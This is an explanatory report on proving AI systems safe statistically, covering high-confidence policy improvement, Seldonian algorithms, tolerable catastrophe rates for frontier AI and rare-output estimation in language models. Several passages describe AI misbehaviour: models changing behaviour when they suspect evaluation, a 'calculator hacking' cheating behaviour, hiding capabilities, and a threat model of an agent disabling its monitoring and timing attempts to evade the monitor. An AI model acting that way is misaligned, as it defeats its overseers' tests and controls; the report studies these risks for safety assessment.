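A policy that appears to meet its limit at the end of training may still exceed it, because training selected the policy partly for its good results. Suppose the limit is one failure in a thousand episodes, and training produces 100 candidate policies that all fail twice as often as that. If each runs for 1,000 episodes, about 14 will have no failures. A designer who picks one of these will have a policy with no recorded failures but a true failure rate of twice the limit.

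The designer therefore needs to test the chosen policy on new episodes. Lu and Yi's algorithm for learning without a model includes this test. It calculates an upper bound on the failure probability from new episodes, and if the bound is above δ, it returns "unresolved" instead of a policy. If those episodes are simulated, the bound applies only to the simulator.

Proofs about the training process don't remove the need for such a test. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy its method uses during learning keeps its expected cost within the limit. This guarantee depends on the theory's assumptions and doesn't bound the cost of the worst episode. Experiments can only estimate the expected cost from a finite number of episodes.

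Training to exactly the required rate also makes the final test very hard to pass. Return usually rises with risk, so the learner tends to take as much risk as the limit allows, leaving almost no margin. It is better to train to a stricter limit than the one the designer has to demonstrate. The mixture of A and B would have only a 5% chance of completing the 2,995 catastrophe-free episodes needed to show a rate below 10⁻³, compared with 74% for B alone.

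## Can a learning algorithm guarantee limits on harm from the data it has?

A learning algorithm can include a final test and return a policy only if it passes. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents such an algorithm for a user who has a working policy and a log of its results. The user chooses a minimum expected return, usually that of the current policy, and an error probability α. The probability that the algorithm returns a policy below the minimum is then at most α. If no policy passes, the algorithm returns "no solution found" and the user keeps the current policy.

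The algorithm uses the old policy's log to evaluate a new policy without running it. This method, called off-policy evaluation, is useful when even a short trial of a bad policy could cost money or injure someone.

### From a log to a guarantee

The algorithm first splits the log, using a fifth of the episodes to search for a candidate policy and the rest to test it. If it searched and tested on the same episodes, it would tend to pick a policy that looked good on them by chance. Even with two policies to choose from, the chance of wrongly approving one could be as high as 2α.

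To estimate a new policy's return, the algorithm multiplies the return of each logged episode, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, by an importance weight:

weight = [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_old(a₁|s₁)] × [π_new(a₂|s₂) / π_old(a₂|s₂)] × …

Each ratio is the new policy's probability of taking the logged action divided by the old policy's. If the new policy brakes with probability 0.8 in a situation where the old one braked with probability 0.4, braking there doubles the episode's weight. The average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's return, as long as the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take.

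The algorithm then calculates a lower bound, using a formula from Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*. It caps each weighted return at a value c, and takes the mean Y and standard deviation s of the capped values over n episodes:

lower bound = Y − s√(2 ln(2/α) / n) − 7c ln(2/α) / (3(n − 1)).

The cap, c, keeps a few very large weights from making the bound too loose to be useful. Capping can only lower the average, so the result is still a valid lower bound. The algorithm sets c using a twentieth of the data, which it then leaves out when calculating the bound.

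Suppose 1,000 test episodes have a mean return of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.5, with c at 10 and α at 5%. The formula gives a lower bound of 0.57. Hoeffding's inequality, an older bound that ignores the standard deviation, gives only 0.31. Student's t-test, which assumes that the average follows a bell curve, gives 0.67. If the current policy's return is 0.60, the algorithm would approve the new policy only with the t-test.

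The t-test's guarantee is only approximate because its assumption is usually false. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, also gives only an approximate guarantee. Thomas and colleagues compared the methods on 100,000 artificial data sets with occasional very large values, like those of weighted returns. The capped formula never gave a false bound, while the bootstrap gave one about 5% of the time, which was the intended rate.

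They then tested the whole algorithm on a small grid maze, a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the selection of online advertisements using data from a large company. In the car task, the algorithm could justify an improvement after 900 episodes using the capped formula, or after 400 with a more careful search for the candidate. Using the bootstrap, it sometimes needed only 50 episodes.

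With α at 5%, the algorithm wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time in the car task and never in the other two. But the advertising results come from only ten trials, which would have about an 11% chance of showing no errors even if the true error rate were 20%.

### Why long episodes need so much data

An importance weight is the product of the probability ratios at every step. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 logged actions, the weight is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. In a 20-second driving episode with 200 decisions, a ratio of 1.07 per decision gives a weight of about 750,000.

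Suppose the old policy flips a coin to choose between two actions at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always takes the first action. On average, one logged episode in 1,048,576 will match the new policy at every step, and all the others will have a weight of zero. A log of a million episodes has a 39% chance of containing no match. If there is no match, the estimated return is zero and the algorithm rejects the new policy.

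The same error is dangerous when estimating harm, because the estimate is also zero and the new policy looks perfectly safe. Harm can also look rarer than it is when the algorithm caps large weights or when the old policy never took some of the new policy's actions. An algorithm that limits harm therefore needs an upper bound on harm that allows for the largest possible weight.

In the coin-flip example, the matching episodes are a fair sample of what the new policy would do. If 2,995 of them contained no catastrophe, the exact binomial bound would put the new policy's catastrophe rate below 10⁻³ per episode at 95% confidence. But collecting that many matches would take about 3.1 billion logged episodes. Running the new policy directly would take only 2,995 episodes, but it would expose people to the risk that off-policy evaluation was meant to avoid.

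### Seldonian algorithms

The 2015 algorithm protects only the expected return. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues extended the idea to any limit that a user can express as a measurable quantity. They called such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* who predicts the future statistically.

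The user writes a function g(θ), where θ is a policy or other trained model, so that g(θ) is above zero whenever θ is unacceptable. If a(D) is the model that the algorithm returns from a data set D, the algorithm must satisfy

P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − α.

(Thomas and colleagues write δ for what is called α here.) A user can set several limits, each with its own α.

The algorithm usually splits the data in two. It uses the first part to search for a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the test, and the second part to calculate a high-confidence upper bound on g for that candidate. If the bound is at or below zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found". The user needs to know how to measure unacceptable behaviour, but not which models are acceptable.

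UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a summary by the researchers who did the work, explains that the algorithm must be able to return no model, because the user may set limits that no model can meet or ask for high confidence from too little data. The guarantee is probabilistic because an algorithm that had to be certain of meeting the limits would never return a model.

An algorithm that uses the t-test or the bootstrap is only "quasi-Seldonian", because its guarantee depends on assumptions that may be false. The main experiments all set α at 5%.

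| Task | Data | Trials | How often the algorithm broke the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicants (artificial data), Hoeffding | About 300,000 applicants before it usually returned a solution | 200 | Never |
| Job applicants (artificial data), t-test | About 10,000 applicants before it usually returned a solution | 200 | Less than 5% |
| Predicting whether grades exceed 3.0 | Samples from 43,303 students | 250 per sample size | Less than 5% |
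| Insulin dosing (simulated patient) | 5 to 365 days | 200 per amount of data | Never |

In the grade experiments, the algorithms used nine entrance exam scores to predict Brazilian students' grades in their first three semesters. Three standard methods overestimated men's grades relative to women's by about 0.27 points on a four-point scale. The user's limit on this gap was 0.05. The quasi-Seldonian versions kept the gap to 0.03 or less, but their predictions were slightly less accurate overall.

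They ran 43,303 times, leaving out a different student each time, and always returned a solution. But the researchers measured the gap only once, across all the predictions together, so this result is much weaker evidence for the 5% guarantee than the results from 250 separate samples in the yes-or-no version of the task. In that version, the Seldonian methods enforced five different definitions of fairness, while two other methods designed for fairness each violated at least one.

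Members of the same group applied a similar algorithm, RobinHood, to loans, predictions of reoffending and an online tutorial. For the tutorial, the algorithm had to improve the teaching without treating groups of students unfairly.

### The insulin experiment

The insulin experiment is closest to the control problems in which catastrophes occur. People with type 1 diabetes often use a calculator to decide how much insulin to inject before a meal. The dose is

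(blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates / CR,

where CF and CR are settings for each patient. With blood sugar at 158, a target of 108, CF at 12.5, a meal containing 60 grams of carbohydrate and CR at 10, the dose is 4 + 6 = 10 units. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, and too little leaves it too high.

A simulated doctor chose a range for each setting, and the calculator drew new values from these ranges every day. The algorithm then looked for narrower ranges that would control blood sugar better. The user required that low blood sugar not become more common or severe than under the doctor's ranges.

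The algorithm sometimes found an improvement with one month of data, and always did with about five months. It never broke the limit in the 200 trials at any amount of data. A similar algorithm without the limit often made low blood sugar worse when it had little data, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar.

The experiment needed so little data partly because the algorithm had only 27 options, each covering a quarter of the doctor's original range. It could evaluate each option using the roughly one in four days when the settings fell within it. The settings stayed the same all day, so each day had one ratio instead of a product of hundreds. A driving policy that makes ten decisions a second doesn't have this advantage.

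### What α does and doesn't limit

The 5% in these experiments limits how often the algorithm returns an unacceptable policy, not the share of episodes that contain a catastrophe. Thomas and colleagues explain that if someone drew many complete data sets and ran the algorithm on each, at most about 5% of the resulting models would break the limit on harm.

What "unacceptable" means depends entirely on g. If g only requires a higher return, a policy that crashes in one episode out of 100 can satisfy it by being faster in the other 99. To limit catastrophes, the user has to write

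g(θ) = P(catastrophe in an episode under θ) − δ.

With δ at 10⁻³ and α at 5%, the algorithm has at most a 5% chance of returning a policy that causes a catastrophe in more than one episode in a thousand. Thomas and colleagues give a similar example, in which g limits a tumour classifier's probability of missing a cancer to 0.1%.

The insulin limit was relative, because it only forbade making low blood sugar worse than it was under the current policy. A relative limit is sensible when the current policy is acceptable. But if the current policy causes a catastrophe in one episode out of 100, a new policy that does the same would pass.

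The guarantee also covers all runs of the algorithm, including those that return nothing. Suppose 1,000 companies run it and every candidate policy is slightly over the limit. The algorithm may return a policy to 50 companies and nothing to the other 950. This meets the 5% guarantee, although all 50 deployed policies are unacceptable. A company with an approved policy therefore can't assume that the policy has a 95% chance of being safe, because that probability depends on how many of the candidates are safe.

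### How much data a strict limit takes

The choice of bound makes a large difference when harm is rare. The table assumes that the tester runs the candidate directly, so no weights are needed, and sees no harm. The second row uses the empirical Bernstein bound, which is the formula behind the 2015 algorithm with the cap set to 1.

| Bound, at 95% confidence | Episodes to show a rate below 10⁻³ | Episodes to show a rate below 10⁻⁶ |
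|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 2,995 | 3 million |
| Empirical Bernstein | 8,600 | 8.6 million |
| Hoeffding | 1.5 million | 1.5 trillion |
| t-test or bootstrap | 2 (not valid) | 2 (not valid) |

Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of √(ln(1/α) / 2n) to the harm rate observed over n episodes. At α = 0.05, reducing this margin to 10⁻³ takes ln(20) / (2 × 10⁻⁶), or about 1.5 million, episodes. A limit ten times as strict takes 100 times as many episodes, while the exact bound needs ten times as many. The margin is this large because it allows for outcomes that vary as much as coin flips, and an event that happens once in a thousand episodes varies far less.

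The t-test fails completely when no episode in the data contains harm. The standard deviation is then zero, so the test gives an upper bound of zero after only two episodes. The bootstrap does the same, because it can only resample harmless episodes. A policy that harms someone in 1% of episodes has a 37% chance of causing no harm in 100 episodes, and the t-test's upper bound would then fall within any limit, however strict.

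The quasi-Seldonian algorithms worked well in the published experiments because the limits were on quantities like average prediction error or daily blood sugar, which vary in every sample. Those results are not evidence that the same tests would work for rare catastrophes. To limit catastrophes, a designer should use the exact bound when each episode either contains a catastrophe or doesn't, and the empirical Bernstein bound when harm varies in size.

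Lowering α requires much less extra data than lowering δ, the allowed catastrophe rate. Under the exact bound, reducing α from 5% to one in a million multiplies the data required by 4.6, while the same reduction in δ multiplies it by about 50,000.

### Later work

Newer bounds, such as those Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed, need less data. Theirs are based on betting, as is the running score that Snyder and colleagues use to compare robots. When no harm occurs and the bets are as large as the method allows, such a bound needs about as many episodes as the exact binomial one. It also works for harms of varying size. But with any valid bound, showing that the catastrophe rate is below 10⁻³ from harmless episodes alone takes at least about 3,000 of them.

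Researchers have also relaxed the assumption that the future will resemble the logged data. Thomas and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that their guarantee is only approximate when conditions change, and that companies often retrain advertising policies daily for this reason. In 2020 Chandak and colleagues fitted a trend to a policy's past performance and tested whether its forecast performance was good enough. This method works for gradual changes but not for sudden ones, such as a city's first major power cut.

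Giguere and colleagues (2022) dealt with a different kind of change, in which the mix of people shifts between training and use. Their algorithms guarantee fairness after the shift if the user can state the new proportions or a range for them. The same reasoning could apply to a car that will meet more flooded roads, if someone knows roughly how many more and the log contains enough flooded roads.

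Another approach keeps the new policy close to the current one. In 2019 Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes proposed SPIBB, which counts how often each action appears in the log in each situation. Where an action is rare, the new policy takes it with the same probability as the current one, so the two can differ only where there is plenty of data. In 2021 Satija and colleagues extended SPIBB to several objectives, so that the new policy should be at least as good as the current one on each. In 2023 Wienhöft and colleagues showed that SPIBB's guarantees need less data than earlier proofs suggested.

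SPIBB avoids the product of importance weights by estimating what each action leads to. But it requires a manageable number of distinct situations, which a car with cameras doesn't have. And if the old policy mishandles a rare emergency, the log will contain few examples of anything better, so SPIBB's caution will lead the new policy to mishandle it too.

### Refusals and repeated tests

The most common practical complaint is that these algorithms refuse too often. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) warns that RobinHood can be overly conservative and that its search method is hard to apply to large data sets. Under a strict limit on catastrophes, these algorithms would normally refuse even good policies, because a policy with half the allowed catastrophe rate usually fails a test that permits no catastrophes.

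The algorithm is right to refuse a new policy when it lacks evidence, but refusing isn't always safe. The current policy then stays in use, and if that policy is dangerous, refusing a better one leads to avoidable deaths. The algorithm is easiest to defend when the current policy is known to be acceptable or the machine can stay switched off.

Refusals also tempt users to change a setting and rerun the algorithm on the same data until a candidate passes. If they do, the guarantee no longer holds, because the test data have influenced the choice of candidate.

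Even with new data each time, the chance of at least one wrong approval grows with the number of updates. The 2015 paper stated that this chance is at most 2α over k rounds. Thomas (2017) corrected the bound to kα in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. If a company updates its policy every week with α at 5%, kα exceeds 1 within a year, so the bound gives no guarantee for the whole year. Keeping the yearly chance below 5% requires an α of about 0.1% for each update. By the exact bound, each test for a catastrophe rate below 10⁻³ would then take about 6,900 new episodes instead of 2,995.

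Thomas and colleagues nevertheless recommended a version that keeps its old test data between rounds. They expected the resulting bias to be small compared with how conservative their capped formula is, and the low error rates in their experiments support this for those tasks. Keeping old data is riskier with the exact binomial bound, which is only slightly conservative.

### Limits that nobody wrote

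A Seldonian algorithm enforces only the limits it has been given. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework doesn't address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. In their insulin experiment, the algorithm kept low blood sugar from getting worse but often increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar, because no limit covered that.

With a limit on high blood sugar instead, the algorithm returned "no solution found" in every trial. This was correct, because each of the 27 options would have either broken the new limit or controlled blood sugar worse overall. Users who try to set a limit on every harm they can think of may therefore find that no policy passes.

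A written limit can also miss part of what the user cares about. *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (NeurIPS 2019) presents an algorithm called RobinHood. A reviewer objected that RobinHood enforces statistical properties, which is not the same as making decisions fair. Similarly, a limit on collisions would not stop a robotaxi from blocking an ambulance unless the limit also covered such delays and the log recorded them.

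## Does a tolerable rate make sense for AI that could cause irreversible global harm?

Regulators already set limits on how often accidents may kill many people at once. They often draw the limit as an F/N curve, which shows the highest yearly frequency (F) they accept for accidents that kill at least N people. The accepted frequency falls as N rises. Some researchers want similar limits for the most capable AI systems, whose failures might include helping someone release a deadly virus or permanently escaping human control.

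The curves differ widely even for familiar hazards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the accepted frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 10⁻⁶ per year, in a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, to 10⁻¹¹ in a Swiss limit for tunnels and fixed installations. The curves also differ in slope. A proportional rule requires an accident that kills ten times as many people to be ten times as rare, while the Dutch guideline for hazardous installations requires it to be a hundred times as rare. The table extends both slopes from the British figure to the world's population.

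| Deaths | Accepted yearly frequency, proportional rule | Accepted yearly frequency, steeper rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 million | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² |
| 8 billion | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ |

These curves support the principle that worse outcomes should be rarer, but nobody designed them for human extinction, and they don't provide a usable limit for it. Even the proportional rule gives a limit for extinction about 8,000 times lower than the yearly probability of a large asteroid impact, which *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) puts at about one in a billion.

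### Why set a number at all?

A company that releases an AI system accepts some risk, whether or not it states how much. Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI argue that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Limits in a common unit, such as expected deaths, also let a company compare the risk of a cyberattack with that of a biological attack and spend its safety budget where it helps most.

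They don't think companies should rely on such limits alone, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable and a strict limit would reward a company for producing a low estimate. They recommend using risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards when a model reaches them. For example, a company could work out how much help with making a biological weapon would push the risk above its limit, then test whether the model can give that much. Testing for an ability is much easier than estimating how many people would misuse it and succeed.

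Any limit also has to state what it covers. US regulators once limited the risk from each of three hazards in a rocket launch to 30 in a million, but later replaced those limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. For AI, the total risk depends on how many companies and releases there are. If ten companies each make ten major releases, and each release has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a global catastrophe, the combined chance is about 1%.

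### What the rules and company policies require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, but the estimates can be qualitative. The Code doesn't set a maximum probability for these risks, so each company decides what level of risk is acceptable and defines its risk levels mainly by what its models can do.

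California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million for violating it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition sets numerical thresholds for severity but not for probability.

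*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The scores reflect what the companies had written by late 2025, so their actual practice could be better or worse.

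None of the 12 is known to have stated a maximum probability of catastrophe, though some frameworks contain other numbers. For example, xAI's 2025 framework requires its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries in a test. Converting this failure rate into a probability of catastrophe would require knowing who would ask such questions and what they could do with the answers.

Stelling and colleagues judged the frameworks against a 2025 proposal from Campos and colleagues. Under that proposal, a company would state the probability and severity of harm it accepts, then choose measurable signs of risk and specify how strong its safeguards must be when each sign reaches a given level. If the safeguards fell short, the company would have to pause development or deployment.

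### An event that can happen only once

A car company can estimate a crash rate by counting crashes, but a catastrophe that ends civilisation can happen only once. Even if each year were an independent trial, ten years without such an event would show only that its yearly probability was below 26%, at 95% confidence. For extinction, the record is also biased, because people can examine it only if humanity has survived, however dangerous the past was.

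Aviation became safer partly because investigators found the causes of crashes and manufacturers fixed them. Engineers couldn't learn this way from an AI failure that caused irreversible global harm, because the first such failure would also be the last. Even a low yearly risk matters, because 0.1% a year compounds to 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years.

People also disagree about how large the loss would be. Ord and colleagues consider a limit of 1,000 expected deaths for a project that might destroy the Earth. To meet that limit, the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ if we count only the 6.5 billion people alive, and below 10⁻¹¹ if we also count a hundred trillion future lives. Someone who expects advanced AI to save millions of lives might accept a much higher risk. More data on AI systems wouldn't settle this disagreement.

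Finally, a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, note that language models sometimes infer that someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. When that happens, a test without failures can't bound the failure rate in use, even if the test is long and its trials are independent.

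These are good reasons not to treat a global catastrophe rate as something a developer can measure, but probabilities can still be useful for decisions. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against the 1986 launch that killed its crew, even though they had no large statistical trials either. The paper argues that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice.

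It also answers the worry that anyone could block a project by claiming a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. The probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. If a decision-maker thinks the risk is 1%, it exceeds every limit in the table above, so it doesn't matter which limit is used. The exact limit matters only when someone claims that the risk is extremely low, and such claims have their own problem.

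### When the safety argument may be wrong

Suppose a report concludes that the probability of catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is the probability if the report's argument is sound. The overall probability also has to include the chance of a mistake:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed).

If the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is one in 100 if it is, the result is

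10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁵.

That is 10,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. In their own example, Ord and colleagues instead put the risk if there is a flaw at one in 1,000, which gives a total of just over one in a million.

Lowering the report's estimate hardly reduces the total risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist's estimate that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, was below 10⁻⁴⁰. Replacing 10⁻⁹ with 10⁻⁴⁰ in the calculation above lowers the total by only a hundredth of a percent.

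A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. A study of biomedical papers estimated that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

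A safety analysis of an earlier collider in New York put the yearly risk of one kind of disaster below 2 × 10⁻⁹. The analysis had about 30 steps, so if each had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%. The collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the analysis had ignored a problem with relying on the Earth's survival as evidence. Their corrected estimate was below 10⁻¹² per year, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean the danger was underestimated.

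Uncertainty can lower a probability as well as raise it, but when an argument gives one in a billion, almost any other plausible value is higher. One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping the pencil seems equally likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. This reply is weaker for advanced AI, because people have described plausible ways it could cause a global disaster.

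A second argument can reduce the risk from a flaw in the first. If each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk falls from 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻⁸. The safety report for the Large Hadron Collider similarly used three arguments, each covering the case in which the previous one failed. But independence is as difficult to establish for arguments as for separately written programs. For instance, two safety arguments about the same AI system may both depend on the assumption that it isn't hiding what it can do.

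Aviation's calculated limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour could rest on flawed arguments too. But airplanes fly tens of millions of hours a year, so a badly wrong calculation would probably show up in the accident record, and the industry would survive to correct it.

### One conversation in a billion

Smaller failures of AI systems happen often enough that we can count them. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day. If a model has a billion conversations a day and fails in one out of a billion, it fails once a day on average.

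Showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ at 95% confidence takes 3 billion conversations without a failure, which is three days of use at this volume. Recognising failures is much harder than collecting the conversations. If an automated checker wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000, people would have to review 100,000 false alarms a day. A checker that can't recognise a certain kind of failure would also miss every instance of it.

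The catastrophe rate also depends on how often a failed conversation leads to a catastrophe. A model that fails once a day would cause a catastrophe about every 2,700 years if one failure in a million led to one, and about every three years if one in 1,000 did. Nobody knows this ratio for the most serious kinds of misuse.

Highly capable models still make elementary mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and close variants of a question.

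Much of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gives four correct answers in a row only 89% of the time. The researchers also built the test from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so it doesn't estimate the error rate in ordinary use. But it shows that a model's ability to answer a question is weak evidence that it will answer correctly every time, and a 3% failure rate is far above one in a billion.

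### Estimating failure rates before release

Developers need to estimate these rates before a billion people use the model. Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, took real conversations with an older model, deleted its last reply and had the new model write a replacement. They used another model to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies. Because the prompts came from real users, the new model showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as it did in real use.

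The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a kind of cheating that was new in GPT-5.1. The method predicted it in 1.7 conversations per 100,000, but it occurred in 35, so the prediction was too low by a factor of 21. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall, although the method was usually better when a rate changed substantially.

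The study's threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 0.003% of conversations. At a billion conversations a day, misbehaviour just below that threshold would happen almost 30,000 times a day. The method is therefore useful for common problems but provides little information about the rare ones that would matter most.

A dangerous answer can be rare because the model seldom gives it, even when asked. Angell and colleagues asked five small models 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave only its single most likely answer to each. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each question, at least one was harmful for 74% of the questions.

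To estimate such probabilities faster, they used importance sampling, drawing answers from a version of the model whose internal signals they had changed to make it less likely to refuse. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than random testing. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

The estimates depended heavily on wording. For one question about spreading prejudice, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million. For the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings, it was 19%. A low rate for one version of a question is therefore poor evidence about what users will see. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and its comparison samples were too few to check probabilities far below one in 10,000.

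### Forecasting from small samples

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each query's chance of producing a bad output, even if it had never produced one, and studied how the highest chance grows with the number of queries. In their model, the logarithm of this highest chance, which is negative, shrinks toward zero by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

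Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing the bad output, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁶ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest of 100,000 queries has a chance of about one in 2,400, and the riskiest of a billion about one in 12. If it shrank by a fifth with every tenfold increase, including the first, the riskiest of a billion would have a chance of about one in 48.

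The method fits the trend to the ten riskiest queries in a sample. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Most of these tests measured the chance of one specific sentence or keyword, because checking every possible harmful answer would have taken far more computation.

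The largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the sample. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would extend the trend a thousand times further than anyone has checked. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later queries resemble earlier ones, which is unlikely when attackers change their questions to get past a model's safeguards.

### Probabilities near one in a billion

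Researchers have tested methods for estimating the probabilities of much rarer outputs, but mostly in tiny models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often random input would make models with one, two or four layers produce a particular next word or word fragment. The true probabilities were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, while Wu and Hilton used 4.3 billion runs to find the true values. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would occur only about four times even in that many runs.

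Two of their methods combined importance sampling with a search for inputs that produce the rare output. These generally did best, but they can estimate zero when the search finds nothing. Another method needs no search. It splits the model's internal signals for each input into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,000 real examples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The resulting estimate is right only if the two parts are independent.

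In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that this method tends to overestimate probabilities. Their alternative, which applies multilevel splitting to the model's internal signals, often scored better when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older method could score better because of its upward bias. For catastrophic risks, overestimating is usually the safer mistake, though it may also keep a useful system out of service.

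*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applied rare-event estimation to 12 larger models, including two frontier ones, to estimate how often prompts would make a model use an extreme amount of computing resources. Such extreme use is a real problem for operators and is easy to measure, but there is no similar way to measure a model's contribution to a global catastrophe.

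### Limiting the steps before a catastrophe

Since nobody can count global catastrophes, developers can try to limit the events that would come before one. Suppose a catastrophe would require an AI agent to try to disable its monitoring, the monitor to miss the attempt, and a separate security system to fail. If the agent tries this in one task out of a million, the monitor misses one attempt in 100, and the security system fails one time in 1,000, the probability per task is

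10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹¹.

Each of these numbers is large enough to test. But if agents perform a billion tasks a day, all three failures would happen together between three and four times a year.

The calculation also assumes that every route to catastrophe passes through these steps. A model that gives harmful advice to a person may never need to disable anything. The calculation further assumes that the second and third probabilities stay the same after the earlier failures occur. A capable agent might try only when it expects the monitor to miss the attempt, and the same skill might help it defeat the security system. Limiting earlier steps works best when they are easy to recognise and the agent can't choose when to attempt them.

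### Arguing by safety case

A safety case can combine this kind of evidence without reducing it to a single rate. Stelling and colleagues describe three main safety arguments for frontier AI. A developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to attempt harmful actions.

The first argument is the easiest to test, but it holds only if the tests bring out everything the model can do, and it fails once the model becomes capable enough. The second holds only if the people or programs testing the safeguards are at least as good at defeating them as the model would be. The third depends on showing that good behaviour in tests will continue in untested situations, and there is no established way to do this.

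Writing the argument down lets critics attack particular assumptions, which they can't do with a bare claim of 10⁻⁹. But somebody still has to decide whether the argument is strong enough, which means judging how likely it is to be wrong. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team assess the risk, another try to show that the danger is real, and outsiders repeat the calculations.

### An agent that avoids unprecedented events

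A more ambitious idea is to design an agent that won't cause any kind of event that has never happened before. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter describe one in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). The agent considers many models of the world and updates their probabilities as it learns. It then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable of the models it still considers plausible. It can also hand a decision to a mentor, which may be a person or a policy already known to be safe.

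For example, an agent might have two models that make identical predictions until some new event occurs, such as the release of an artificial virus. The agent assigns a probability of 99.9% to the first model, which predicts that life then continues normally, and 0.1% to the second, which predicts that the agent will never receive any reward again. The agent can't distinguish the models using experience from before the event, so the second model's probability stays at 0.1% until then.

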